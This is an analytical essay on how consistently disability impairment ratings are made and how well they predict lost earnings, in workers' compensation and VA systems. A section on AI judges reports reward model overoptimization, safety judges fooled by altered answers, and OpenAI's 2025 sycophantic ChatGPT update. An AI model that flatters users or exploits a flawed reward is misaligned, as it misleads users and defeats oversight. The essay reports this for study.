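A schedule should lead different doctors to the same rating for the same injury. Researchers can test this by having several doctors rate one person. But doctors can agree on a rating that is wrong. If every doctor rated a certain knee injury at 10% and workers with that injury lost nothing, the ratings would agree perfectly but overstate their loss. To test how well ratings predict loss, researchers have to decide what loss the rating stands for and then measure it, usually years later.

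### Reviews of ratings that somebody doubted

The highest published error rates come from Christopher Brigham, a physician who edited the AMA's newsletter on the Guides. In a 2005 review of 2,100 cases, his reviewers judged 80% of the ratings wrong. WorkCompCentral's *Erroneous Ratings Data* reports that 89% of the wrong ratings were too high. The average fifth-edition rating was 14.2% before the review and 6.2% after it.

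Brigham, Uejo and colleagues (2010), in *Impairment Ratings*, describe a larger review of 6,233 ratings, in which the reviewers disagreed with 78%. For the 5,082 whole-person ratings made under the fifth edition, the average was 18.3% originally and 8.3% after revision. Under the Texas payment rule, a ten-point difference amounts to 30 weeks of benefits.

The samples were not random, because somebody had sent each rating for review, and people tend to send the ratings they doubt. Suppose a state produces 1,000 ratings, of which 100 are wrong. If insurers refer 80 of the wrong ratings and 20 of the correct ones, reviewers will find an error rate of 80% when the true rate is 10%. Brigham and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random. They also cite a 2008 study of 40 randomly chosen files at The Hartford, an insurer, in which an expert disagreed with half of the ratings and considered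 nearly all of those too high. A 50% disagreement rate is still poor, but it is well below 80%.

The reviewers worked from written reports and did not examine the workers. They also judged the original rating before replacing it, so their ratings were not blind. Brigham also had a commercial interest, since the article about the 2,100 cases ends by offering his firm's training to claims professionals, attorneys and doctors. Insurers save money when a rating falls, so a finding that most ratings are too high gives them a reason to buy training and reviews. The reviewers may still have been right, but blind ratings by doctors with no financial stake in the result would be stronger evidence.

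In California, the two sides can jointly choose an "agreed" medical examiner. Brigham and colleagues found a 91% error rate among these examiners, higher than among treating doctors, and the reviewers cut their average rating from 24.5% to 10.9%. This result is hard to explain by doctors' bias alone. A companion article in the newsletter reports that some doctors felt they had to depart from the Guides to remain acceptable to workers' lawyers, but insurers' lawyers also had to accept them and would have had little reason to keep choosing doctors who doubled every rating. The reviewers may have read the Guides more strictly than California doctors did, or insurers may have referred only the most surprising reports for review.

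The error rate was 81% in California and 37% in Hawaii, although both states used the fifth edition. According to Brigham and colleagues, a small group of doctors, most of them trained, did Hawaii's ratings, and others routinely checked their work. Differences in the cases referred could explain some of the gap. Still, agreement probably depends on doctors' training and the chance that someone will check their ratings, as well as on the tables.

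### Second opinions in Texas and California

Texas kept records of workers who received more than one rating for the same injury. *Impairment Rating Trends in the Texas Workers' Compensation System* (1999), by the Research and Oversight Council on Workers' Compensation, covers 807,537 workers, about four-fifths of whom had only one rating. For workers with more than one, the council compared the first and last ratings.

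| Gap between first and last rating | Share of claims with several ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| 1 to 4 points | 33% |
| 5 to 10 points | 29% |
| More than 10 points | 14% |

These figures mostly describe disputed claims, so we can't tell from them how often doctors would disagree about an ordinary claim. The two examinations were also about six months apart on average, and some injuries will have changed in between. Even so, 43% of these workers had ratings at least five points apart, the difference between adjacent spine categories in the edition Texas uses now.

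Campbell and Russell (2000) compared ratings across cities in *The Texas Workers’ Compensation Impairment Rating System*. In the Houston area, medical doctors gave a rating of 10% or more to 34% of workers with carpal tunnel syndrome (a nerve problem in the wrist), compared with 17% in the Fort Worth area. Campbell and Russell did not know how severe each case was, so Houston may have had more severe cases. Severity is less likely to explain differences in ratings for torn knee cartilage, which they considered a fairly uniform injury. In El Paso, 47% of workers who tore this cartilage in 1995 were rated at 10% or more, compared with 21% of those who tore it in 1996.

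California offers a better comparison because different sides often hired doctors to rate the same worker. In a 2005 evaluation for a state commission of labor and employer representatives, RAND, a research organization, found 1,318 cases with ratings from three doctors, one chosen by the worker's side, one chosen by the employer's side, and one whom RAND treated as neutral. Their ratings averaged 37.1%, 28.3% and 30.4% respectively. At the benefit levels RAND assumed, the worker's doctor's rating would bring about $10,000 more than the neutral rating, and the employer's doctor's rating about $4,300 less. RAND could not tell how much of the difference arose because doctors adjusted their ratings to favor the side that chose them, and how much because each side picked doctors already known to rate high or low.

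These ratings came from California's old schedule, which relied partly on a worker's description of pain. Critics blamed that subjectivity for the disagreement. But in a larger set of 17,638 cases with ratings from both sides, the average gap was 11.9 points in Southern California and 4.0 in Northern California. Doctors in both regions used the same schedule, so something else must explain much of the difference, perhaps how readily people went to court.

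Some doctors disagreed about which impairment they were rating, and a table of percentages can't resolve that. When the worker's doctor reported a single back impairment, the employer's doctor did the same in 93% of cases, but when the worker's doctor reported only a loss of grip strength, the employer's doctor agreed in 39%.

### Why equal averages do not show agreement

In the Texas data, when a treating doctor gave the first rating and an insurer's doctor gave the last, the average difference was only 0.3 points. Individual ratings could still have differed by much more, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in an average.

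| Worker | Doctor A | Doctor B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% | +5 |
| 2 | 5% | 0% | −5 |
| 3 | 10% | 5% | −5 |
| 4 | 5% | 10% | +5 |
| Average | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The doctors' ratings have the same average, but the doctors never agree on an individual rating. An insurer that pays thousands of claims would therefore spend the same amount whichever doctor it used. Each worker, though, would gain or lose about $9,500 at the sample Texas wage, depending on which doctor did the examination.

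To find disagreement of this kind, researchers can average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their signs, which gives 5 points here. They can also report the spread of the gaps. Across RAND's 17,638 cases, the doctor hired by the worker gave ratings that averaged 9.1 points higher than those of the employer's doctor. But in a quarter of the cases the worker's doctor was at least 21.5 points higher, and in another quarter at least 3 points lower.

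A high correlation can also mislead, because ratings can correlate without agreeing. If Doctor B always gave twice Doctor A's rating, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the doctors would agree only on workers they both rated as having no impairment.

### Agreement on written cases

Researchers can keep money and lawyers from influencing ratings by giving every rater the same written case. Forst, Friedman and Chukwu did this in 2010 with six medical residents and two medical students, in *Reliability of the AMA Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*. After short training sessions, half the raters rated 20 back injuries under the fifth edition of the Guides, and the other half rated the same injuries under the sixth.

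The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between cases rather than between raters, was 0.72 for the fifth edition and 0.65 for the sixth. With so few raters, the difference could easily be chance, but the sixth edition was supposed to improve reliability and the results show no improvement. Forst and colleagues call both editions relatively reliable but note wider disagreement on individual cases.

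So more than a quarter of the variation came from something other than the injury, even though everyone read identical findings and nobody's payment depended on the rating. In practice, doctors also have to find the muscle guarding or measure the movement themselves, which could add disagreement. But the raters were beginners, and experienced doctors might agree more.

The 2025 study of the spine chapter, *Comparative Analysis of Spine and Pelvis Impairment Rating Using the AMA Guides*, used two very experienced doctors. It reports a concordance of 0.99 and describes this as excellent agreement between the two raters. (Unlike an ordinary correlation, concordance falls when one set of ratings is consistently higher than the other.) However, the calculation used the averages for the two editions, not for the two doctors, so the figure seems to show only that the old and new rules gave similar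 ratings. The doctors did give the same answers when they repeated the exercise eight weeks later.

The cases were worked examples from the 2008 book, so two members of the panel that revised the rules should be able to rate them consistently. The test provides little evidence about how consistently busy physicians apply the rules when they see an injured worker once and have to decide which findings are real.

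### What injured Californians earned

RAND's evaluation also tested whether California's ratings predicted workers' earnings, since the ratings were supposed to reflect a worker's reduced ability to compete for jobs. It linked state rating records for injuries between 1991 and early 1997 to the wages that employers reported for unemployment insurance.

The hard part is estimating what injured workers would have earned without the injury. Their old wage is a poor guide, because they might have had raises, changed jobs or been laid off anyway. RAND instead matched each worker with up to five uninjured coworkers at the same firm who had similar time on the job and had earned within 10% of the same amount over the previous year. The proportional loss was

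(coworkers' average earnings − injured worker's earnings) / coworkers' average earnings,

with all earnings totaled over the three years after the injury. If the coworkers averaged $120,000 and the injured worker earned $102,000, the loss was $18,000, or 15%.

RAND matched injured workers to coworkers on only one year of earnings, yet the two groups had earned nearly the same in all three years before the injury. It found matches for 241,685 claims, about 69% of the total. Most of the unmatched claims came from small firms, where few coworkers had similar pay. RAND also could not tell from the wage records whether someone with no earnings had stopped working or moved to another state.

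On average, the ratings tracked losses. Before adjustments for age and occupation, workers rated at 1–10% lost about 6% of their earnings over three years, those rated at 41–50% lost about 36%, and those rated at 91–100% lost about 64%. The pattern also held within most kinds of injury, so workers with higher-rated knee injuries generally lost more than those with lower-rated ones.

A higher rating might cause the loss it seems to predict, because it brings more money, which could allow a worker to stay home longer. RAND looked for this effect and found little evidence of it.

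### The same rating with different losses

The schedule did much worse at comparing one part of the body with another. In most rating ranges, workers with shoulder injuries lost a larger share of their earnings than workers with back injuries, and workers with knee injuries lost a smaller share. Workers with psychiatric injuries lost more than 38% on average even in the lowest rating groups, which was more than workers with other injuries lost at almost any rating RAND compared.

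These are the averages for workers with a single injury:

| Injury | Average rating | Average earnings loss over three years | Rating divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finger | 4.0% | 1.9% | 2.15 |
| Knee | 17.0% | 9.3% | 1.83 |
| Back | 21.2% | 16.3% | 1.30 |
| Shoulder | 11.1% | 12.3% | 0.90 |
| Psychiatric | 29.3% | 49.5% | 0.59 |
| Hearing | 10.3% | 21.7% | 0.47 |

Ratings did not treat all injuries alike, since the numbers in the last column differ. A percentage point of knee impairment went with about half a point of lost earnings, and a point of psychiatric impairment with about 1.7, so a worker with a psychiatric injury received far less compensation for each dollar lost than one with a knee injury.

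The psychiatric figures are less reliable than the back figures. RAND had more than 1,500 back cases in each rating group, but usually fewer than 100 psychiatric cases and only 28 in the lowest group. A psychiatric claim may also follow a conflict at work that would have ended the person's job anyway, and a comparison with coworkers attributes that whole loss to the injury. But the gap between psychiatric and back injuries was too large and too consistent to be chance.

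One would expect this if doctors can rank knee injuries by severity but cannot observe how a knee injury compares with depression. Earnings provide a common unit for comparing them, but they can't show whether the ratings account for pain or the loss of a hobby.

RAND also tested California's age adjustment, which raised ratings for workers over 39 and lowered them for younger ones. After RAND corrected for age differences between injured workers and their coworkers, the largest losses were among workers under 30, whose ratings the schedule reduced. The correction relies on an assumption that RAND could not check. Without it, workers under 30 and over 49 both had larger losses than those in between, which also doesn't fit the adjustment.

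Losses varied greatly with whether workers stayed with their old employer, which the rating left out. Among workers rated at 41–50%, the average loss was 34%, but it was 20% for those still at their old employer after one year and 13% for those there after two. Workers who went back may have had milder injuries than their ratings suggested, so this doesn't prove that the job itself prevented the loss. Still, two workers with accurate and identical ratings could have very different losses.

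### From earnings losses to multipliers

In 2004, while RAND was finishing the study, California passed a law that replaced its old rating method with the AMA Guides. The law also required an adjustment for the average long-term loss of income from each type of injury and named RAND's interim report as a source. RAND describes California as the first state to base disability benefits on evidence of how different injuries affect earnings.

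The schedule that took effect in 2005 sorted injuries into eight ranks. Raters multiplied the AMA percentage by a factor that rose from 1.1 for the lowest rank to 1.4 for the highest. Psychiatric injuries got 1.4 and knee injuries about 1.14, so a 10% impairment became 14% if it was psychiatric and about 11% if it was in the knee.

The multipliers raised psychiatric ratings relative to knee ratings by about 22%, which was in the right direction but too little. By RAND's figures, psychiatric ratings would have had to roughly triple relative to knee ratings for both to have the same ratio to losses. RAND had also compared earnings with ratings under the old California method, but the state applied the results to AMA percentages, which value injuries differently. RAND had warned that nobody could predict the outcome without data linking earnings to AMA ratings.

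In a 2012 law, the legislature replaced the ranks with the present uniform multiplier of 1.4, which only the highest rank had received before. Most workers gained, and nobody's multiplier fell. But the workers with the largest losses relative to their ratings gained nothing, and the rating no longer included any correction for the kind of injury.

*Benefits and Earnings Losses for Permanently Disabled Workers in California* (Dworsky, Seabury and colleagues, 2016) estimated that the 2012 law had small but detectable effects on fairness between workers. This is unsurprising, since the ranks had corrected only a small part of the problem. The study also found that permanently disabled workers injured between 2005 and 2012 earned 30% less in the second year after injury than they otherwise would have. Losses were larger for people injured during or after the recession of 2008–2009, and nearly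 half of that increase came from changes in who was hurt, especially a shift toward lower-paid workers. A multiplier based on one decade's earnings would have needed regular updates to stay accurate.

### Earnings and VA ratings

The same pattern appears outside California. *The Relationship Between Impairments and Earnings Losses in Multicondition Studies*, by Burton, Seabury and colleagues, describes an older study of Wisconsin men injured in 1968. Men rated at 1–2% lost 3.6% of their potential earnings over six years, and those rated at 11–15% lost 17.6%. Yet among men rated at 3–5%, those with trunk injuries, mostly to the back, lost 12.3%, while those with arm or hand injuries lost 3.8%.

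Burton and colleagues then defend testing the VA's ratings against actual earnings, even though the VA in particular uses ratings to stand for lost earning capacity, which is not the same as lost pay. They argue that actual earnings are the only independent check, because the ratings are themselves the VA's estimates of lost capacity, and comparing them with lost capacity would only compare the schedule with itself.

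In the late 1960s, the VA checked whether its ratings matched the average loss of earnings. According to GAO, the VA found that the ratings for many conditions did not, and it did little afterward to correct them.

*Final Report for the Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission* (Christensen, McMahon and colleagues, 2007) compared disabled veterans with other veterans. According to testimony published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, disabled veterans' lifetime earnings plus compensation equaled 97% of their peers' earnings.

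This near parity is another average that hides large gaps in both directions. Stars and Stripes' *Study says VA disability pay is too low for some* (2007) reports that the VA paid $28,352 a year to veterans it considered unemployable, whatever their age. One group needed $39,447 to keep up with its peers. A veteran who first became disabled at 65, after a full career, needed only $10,223.

Separate testimony to the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs compared earnings losses across conditions among veterans with a combined rating of 50%. Those with endocrine or genitourinary conditions had no loss of earnings, while those with mental conditions other than post-traumatic stress disorder lost more than 40%. The VA and California wrote their schedules separately, so their shared tendency to underrate mental illness is unlikely to come from a quirk of one schedule. Both systems grew out of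 lists of physical injuries, and an examiner can measure a stiff joint more easily than a lost ability to concentrate.

The choice of comparison group can change these results a great deal. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2023) compared male veterans who were not students and reported no serious physical or mental difficulties. Those with a VA rating earned only $1,900 a year, or 3%, less than those without one. But that comparison leaves out the people whose conditions limit them most. CBO also could not tell why some veterans were neither working nor looking for work. Poor health may have forced them out, VA payments may have let them leave, or they may have had some other reason.

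### Agreement among judges of AI answers

AI developers can easily test agreement, because two judges can read the same answer. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the people OpenAI trained to compare answers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its hired judges on only about 63% of comparisons.

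A percentage of agreement can also look much better than it is when harm is rare. Suppose two judges each flag 5% of answers as harmful, entirely at random. They will both pass 90.25% of the answers and both flag 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5% without reading anything. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The random judges have a kappa of 0. If they instead agreed on 95% of the answers, kappa would be only (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47.

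AI judges have largely replaced people for this work because they are fast and cheap. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), an influential early test, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. But GPT-4 could have matched people partly by sharing their weaknesses, such as a preference for long answers. It also sometimes changed its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, much as a doctor might rate the same patient's back differently on two days.

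Eiras, Zemour, Lin and Mugunthan (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested AI models commonly used to judge whether an answer is harmful. When the style of the answers changed, the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by as much as 24 percentage points. When the researchers altered answers to fool the judges, some judges rated every harmful answer safe. A judge that agrees well with people on ordinary answers can therefore fail on the answers that a model learns to write in training.

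More training for judges can't remove all disagreement. If two doctors test the same reflex on the same day and get different results, one has made a mistake, but two people who disagree about whether a joke is cruel may both understand it perfectly. Developers can partly separate these cases by asking each person again a few weeks later. Someone who gives a different answer the second time was careless or unsure, whereas two people who each repeat their own answer probably hold different standards. Averaging the ratings of more judges reduces the effect of carelessness but hides differences in standards.

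### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model can pass a test of agreement and still fail as a training target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, of OpenAI, measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" scores. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on pairs of answers labeled by the large model.

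They then improved a language model's answers according to a proxy and tracked the gold score. One method was best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning, the trial-and-feedback training described earlier. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

For best-of-n, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

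gold score = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants for each proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gold score rises to 2.5 when d is 5, then falls back to zero when d reaches 10. With larger proxies, and proxies trained on more labels, the gold score improved more before it fell. In reinforcement learning, penalizing drift from the original model worked much like stopping training early, and didn't yield a better gold score for the same amount of drift.

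Selection causes the fall. A proxy's score is partly real quality and partly error. Of two answers, the one with the higher score is usually better. But the highest-scoring of ten thousand is likely to be one that the proxy badly overrates, because a large error is an easy way to get an extreme score. So a proxy that is right about typical answers can be wrong about the ones that training selects.

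But the gold model was only another scorer. Gao and colleagues tested whether proxies agreed with a more trusted scorer, as Brigham's reviewers tested whether doctors agreed with an expert. RAND compared ratings with later outcomes, but neither of these studies did, so Gao's experiment could not reveal a fault that the gold model shared with its proxies.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) argues that overoptimization depends mainly on mistakes near the top of the scale, where a reward model has to tell excellent answers from very good ones. An average error rate over all answers is a poor measure of these mistakes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin, Land and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' accuracy on a test set with how well they worked in use. Accuracy predicted performance well for best-of-n sampling but less reliably for reinforcement learning, where an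 accurate reward model could give poor results if it came from a different model family than the model being trained.

The problem also reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the numbers and released it.

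### What could play the part of earnings

Earnings were a good test of the ratings in California because doctors and lawyers played no part in recording them. Employers reported wages for unrelated reasons, nearly every worker had them, and they were measured in dollars whether the injury was physical or psychological. Developers who want to validate a harm score need a similar outcome that occurs after scoring and that the score did not influence.

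Researchers could check scores for some harms against later outcomes. They could compare a score for insecure code with the number of flaws that attackers or auditors later find in it. They could compare a score for medical answers with what users did next and whether they came to harm, if those users agreed to share their records. For flattery or emotional dependence, they could ask people months later how their decisions had turned out. A thumbs-up given seconds after an answer is a much weaker test, because it measures whether the user liked the answer, which is close to what the reward model already predicts.

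Developers can assign two versions of a model to users at random, so they don't need to find similar people to compare, as RAND did with coworkers. If the version with the better harm score didn't lead to less harm, that would be direct evidence against the score.

This method fails for rare harms. Suppose a model gives decisive help to an attacker once in ten million conversations. A developer would have to follow 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Over the same number of conversations, a version twice as dangerous would produce about six cases instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody should wait for the gravest harms to happen anyway, so developers have to rely on substitutes such as the weapons-planning trial, which have not been tested against real attacks.

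Measuring a separate outcome for each harm would also not test how the harms are weighted against each other. Counts of security flaws could show that one coding answer is worse than another, and follow-up surveys could do the same for flattery, but neither could show how many points of flattery should equal one point of insecure code. California could correct its ratings for knee injuries relative to those for depression because both could be measured by lost earnings.

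## Thresholds, payments and strategic behavior

Two doctors who examine the same worker often give ratings a few points apart, and the payment rule determines how much that difference changes the worker's benefits. If benefits rise steadily with the rating, one point changes them only slightly. A threshold, a rating at which a benefit begins or ends, can make a single point worth more than all the points below it.

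### One point in Texas

Suppose a Texas worker has a back injury rated at 10% and a shoulder injury that one doctor rates at 4% and another at 5%. The combined rating is 13.6% using the first doctor's figure, which rounds to 14%, and 14.5% using the second's, which rounds to 15%. At the sample wage used earlier, the extra point adds three weeks of impairment benefits, worth about $1,900. It also makes the worker eligible for supplemental benefits, which are about $580 a week for someone with no earnings. Garza reports that workers injured in 2015 whose payments were below the weekly maximum drew the supplement for 117 weeks on average. At $580 a week, that is about $68,000. The disagreement about the shoulder could therefore change what the insurer pays the worker by about $70,000.

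Most workers at 15% never collect the supplement. If one in ten does, as among the 2015 claims, the chance of getting it is worth about $6,800 on average, still more than three times the value of an ordinary point. But a worker back at full pay has little reason to contest a 14% rating, while one whose old job is gone has a strong reason to. The insurer has the same reason to contest the second worker's rating if it is 15%.

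The Texas records are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Campbell and Russell found that 28% of workers injured in 1995 whose first rating was between 1% and 5% later received another rating. The share was 52% for first ratings of 11–15% and 73% for 16–20%. The increase from 52% to 73% is the largest between neighboring bands, which would be expected if insurers contested ratings that met the threshold for the supplement. However, the 11–15% band includes ratings of exactly 15%, which also meet the threshold, and severe injuries may be harder to rate regardless of the supplement.

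### The New South Wales reform

New South Wales raised a threshold to pay less. The state's treasurer, Daniel Mookhey, told parliament that psychological injury claims had doubled in six years, while all other claims had grown by 16%. Conrad Curry Law's *Parliamentary crackdown in response to rising rates of psychological injury* reports that he said these claims made up 12% of the total and 38% of the cost. The average cost of a psychological injury claim had risen from A$146,000 to A$288,542 in five years. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the state also froze its main insurer's premium rate for two years, averting a projected rise of 36% over three years.

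The government first wanted a threshold of 31%. To reach it, a worker would have needed severe impairment in at least three of the six areas of life that psychiatrists grade on the state's psychiatric scale. A parliamentary committee rejected the plan. According to Unions NSW's *NSW must drop changes to workers compensation thresholds*, the committee found that a 31% threshold would disqualify people who were not "fit to work in any capacity". The unions wanted the government to save money by clamping down on insurers. Their secretary, Mark Morey, said in LSJ's *Blatantly unacceptable committee rejects NSW plan to cut off psychologically injured workers* that the change would exclude from the compensation scheme "the very people it was set up to support".

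Parliament settled on a threshold of 25% for injuries notified from July 1, 2026, rising in two steps to 28% by 2029. Published summaries disagree about which benefit this threshold applies to. Khoury, in *NSW psychological injury reforms*, ties it to lump sums. But *Workers compensation changes to commence 1 July 2026* (2026), from the Personal Injury Commission, the tribunal that decides these disputes, states that the lump-sum threshold stays at 15%. HSF Kramer says the threshold for weekly payments beyond 130 weeks rises from 15%, which doesn't match the old rules as two actuaries describe them in *From Decisions to Insights* (Burraston and Beens, 2025). Under those rules, even a worker rated at 10% could draw weekly payments for up to 260 weeks, subject to work capacity tests. Only the threshold for suing the employer for damages rose from 15% to 25%.

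| Benefit for psychological injury | Old rating needed | From July 2026 | From July 2027 | From July 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Damages claim against the employer | 15% | 25% | Over 26% | 28% |
| Weekly payments after week 130 | None until week 260, then 21% | 25% | Over 26% | 28% |

A worker who reaches 21% impairment but misses the higher threshold may get another 52 weeks of payments, on terms described in TurksLegal's *Significant Changes Ahead* (2026). The payment is 60% of earlier earnings, minus current earnings. The insurer must have found the worker unable to work, or the worker must be back at work for at least 15 hours a week and earning at least A$225 a week. Police officers, paramedics, firefighters, coal miners and volunteers keep their old rules.

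Khoury reports that 1,514 people reached a rating of at least 15% for a primary psychological injury in 2024–25, and 88 of them reached 25%. Khoury represents injured workers, and Khoury's article is the only published source for both figures. If the figures are right, about 94% of similar workers in future would keep the lump sum but lose the right to sue, and their weekly payments would stop after 130 weeks, or 182 at most.

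The true share may turn out lower, because lawyers now have more reason to look for evidence that would support a 25% rating. Under the old rules, a worker who had reached 21% gained much less from a few more points. Ratings made under one threshold are therefore a poor basis for forecasting ratings under another.

The psychiatric scale also makes the new thresholds coarser than they look. Near them, it can produce only 22%, 24%, 26% or 28%, because a change of one grade in one area of life moves the percentage by about two points. Two psychiatrists who differ by one grade on how well a worker concentrates can therefore put the worker on opposite sides of the 25% threshold. Unless a psychiatrist adjusts the result for treatment or an earlier condition, a worker will need 28% to pass either the 2027 or the 2029 threshold, so the 2029 threshold will exclude nobody who would pass the 2027 one.

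TurksLegal adds that the state's chief psychiatrist will review the scale's reliability and propose an alternative within 18 months. The state has thus attached more money to a rating whose reliability it is still reviewing. It has also moved toward a single assessment that decides every entitlement. A worker can get another only after an "unexpected and material deterioration" of at least ten further points. This limits repeated attempts to get a higher rating, but it makes the first examination matter more. Either side can still dispute the rating before the commission.

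The government's figures show that psychological claims are expensive, but not that someone rated at 20% can work. In California and among US veterans, psychiatric ratings understated lost earnings compared with ratings for physical injuries. If the same is true in NSW, the reform set a higher threshold for injuries whose ratings were already too low. A government can still reasonably argue on budget grounds that employers will pay only so much in premiums and that the most impaired should come first, but that argument doesn't establish who is disabled.

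### Do ratings cluster at the cutoffs?

If people adjust ratings to reach a threshold, too many should fall on one side of it and too few on the other. The best study of this concerns Dutch disability insurance, where the percentage measures lost earning capacity rather than impairment:

degree of disability = (1 − what the person could earn now / what the person earned before) × 100.

Benefits begin at 35% and step up at 45%, 55%, 65% and 80%. An applicant at 34% gets nothing, and one at 35% gets 28% of former earnings.

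*Selective Exercise of Discretion in Disability Insurance Awards* (Garcia-Gomez, Koning and colleagues, 2023) describes how officials determine the degree of disability. A doctor records the applicant's limitations, and an algorithm searches a database for jobs the applicant could still do. An assessor from the public insurance agency then checks the list, starting with the best-paid jobs, and calculates earning capacity from three that are feasible. The assessor can rule out a job as unsuitable, which lowers the earning capacity and raises the degree of disability. While doing so, the assessor can see the effect on the benefit.

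Among about 400,000 applications, degrees of disability bunched just below the three lowest thresholds. Applicants just above 35% had earned 7% less per hour than those just below it and had about 14% more functional limitations. Only 2 of 54 repeat tests at percentages where no benefit changed showed a significant break, so the arithmetic of the formula is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Their explanation is that assessors were correcting what looked like an unfair result. Someone who earned €30 an hour and could now earn €18 has lost 40%, which is above the 35% threshold, and qualifies. A sicker applicant who earned €16 and could now earn €12 has lost only 25% and does not. Near the threshold, assessors' choices of jobs raised the degree of disability by an average of 7.5 points for applicants in the lowest third of wages and 0.9 points for those in the highest third. The help was uneven,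 because low-paid applicants' results also depended more on which assessor they got.

Clustering does not always make decisions worse. Boone (2025), in *Discretion in Clinical Decision Making*, studied 619,907 patients in Chile, where a blood pressure of 140/90 or more counts as hypertension. Up to 62% of the readings that should have fallen just above that threshold were recorded just below it. The affected patients had a lower risk of heart disease, which suggests that staff were partly screening out false alarms.

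Evidence on impairment ratings themselves is much weaker. Campbell and Russell found that Texas doctors favored multiples of five, giving more than twice as many ratings of 5% as of 4%. The one exception they noted was 15%, the threshold for supplemental benefits. Some doctors may have avoided that rating because it would open a long and expensive claim. But the AMA Guides also put many injuries at multiples of five, and Campbell and Russell did not work out how many ratings each percentage should have had, so we can't tell how many ratings the threshold changed.

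### Choosing the doctor

A worker or an insurer can influence a rating by choosing the doctor who makes it. Cabral and Dillender (2025), in *Doctors as Gatekeepers in Social Insurance*, studied Texas examinations for which the state had assigned doctors at random, so differences between doctors could not come from the patients they attracted. Being assigned a doctor one standard deviation more inclined than average to find a continuing impairment raised a claimant's later cash benefits by about 21% and the total cost of the claim by 17%.

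Where claimants could choose their doctor, the more generous doctors treated more of them, and insurers were more likely to dispute those doctors' claims. The two sides' efforts may partly offset each other on average, but not for a worker who doesn't know doctors' reputations or one whose insurer disputes a correct rating.

Texas law does not allow workers to change treating doctors to get a new rating. Yet among workers injured in 1998 who asked for a change after a doctor had declared them at maximum medical improvement, 48% asked within two months of that date. Some probably wanted a better rating. Others may have wanted more treatment from a doctor who thought they were still recovering.

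The Research and Oversight Council on Workers' Compensation found that, for the same injury, treating doctors' ratings averaged 1.4 points above those of the state's designated doctors, who are neutral, while insurers' doctors averaged 5.4 points below them. At the sample wage, 5.4 points is worth about $10,000. In RAND's California cases, however, workers' doctors were further from the neutral doctors than insurers' doctors were.

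The council offered several explanations for the low ratings, including that insurers hire these doctors and save money when ratings fall. Some people in the system also blamed pressure on insurers' staff to close claims quickly, which could lead to examinations before the treating doctor had complete information about the injury. The gaps were largest when the insurer's doctor rated first. Premature examinations could explain this as well as bias could, because an early examination may miss damage that shows up later.

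### Lawyers and added injuries

Workers with lawyers get more money, but they also tend to have worse injuries, so a simple comparison exaggerates how much lawyers raise benefits. Savych and Neumark (2024), in *Unresolved Conflict in Workers' Compensation*, tried to correct for this using more than 950,000 claims from 31 states. They used two influences on hiring a lawyer that should not depend on how badly the worker was hurt: how often other workers in the area hired lawyers for simple injuries such as cuts and fractures, and a delay in the first payment. They estimate that a lawyer raises a worker's benefits by $7,700 to $12,400, compared with an average benefit of around $19,000 in their data.

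The estimate depends on the assumption that delays have no other connection with benefits. But an insurer might pay late because a claim is complicated, and complicated claims may also cost more. Savych and Neumark interviewed lawyers and hearing officials, who thought the assumption was plausible. Many alternative calculations also gave similar results.

Even a perfect estimate of how much lawyers raise awards would not settle the policy dispute. Workers' advocates argue that insurers underpay people who have no lawyer. Employers' advocates reply that lawyers add needless cost and take their fees out of the worker's award. If a lawyer raises an award by $10,000, the insurer may have offered $10,000 too little, or the lawyer may have won $10,000 too much. Finding out which would require comparing the awards with the workers' actual losses.

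A lawyer may also add an injury to the claim. A worker with a damaged back may sleep badly and become depressed, and before 2013 a California worker could ask for a separate rating for each problem. The 2012 law that set the state's uniform multiplier of 1.4 also ended most of these additions. For injuries since 2013, sleep problems, sexual dysfunction and psychiatric disorders that result from a physical injury do not raise the impairment rating, though workers can still get treatment for them. A psychiatric disorder can still count if it followed a violent act or a catastrophic injury, such as the loss of a limb.

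The rule is easy to apply because it does not depend on whether the depression is real. It keeps lawyers from raising a rating with a doubtful diagnosis, but it also means that a worker who cannot sleep because of pain gets nothing for the lost sleep. Disputes shift to whether an injury was catastrophic, since lawyers now have a reason to argue that it was.

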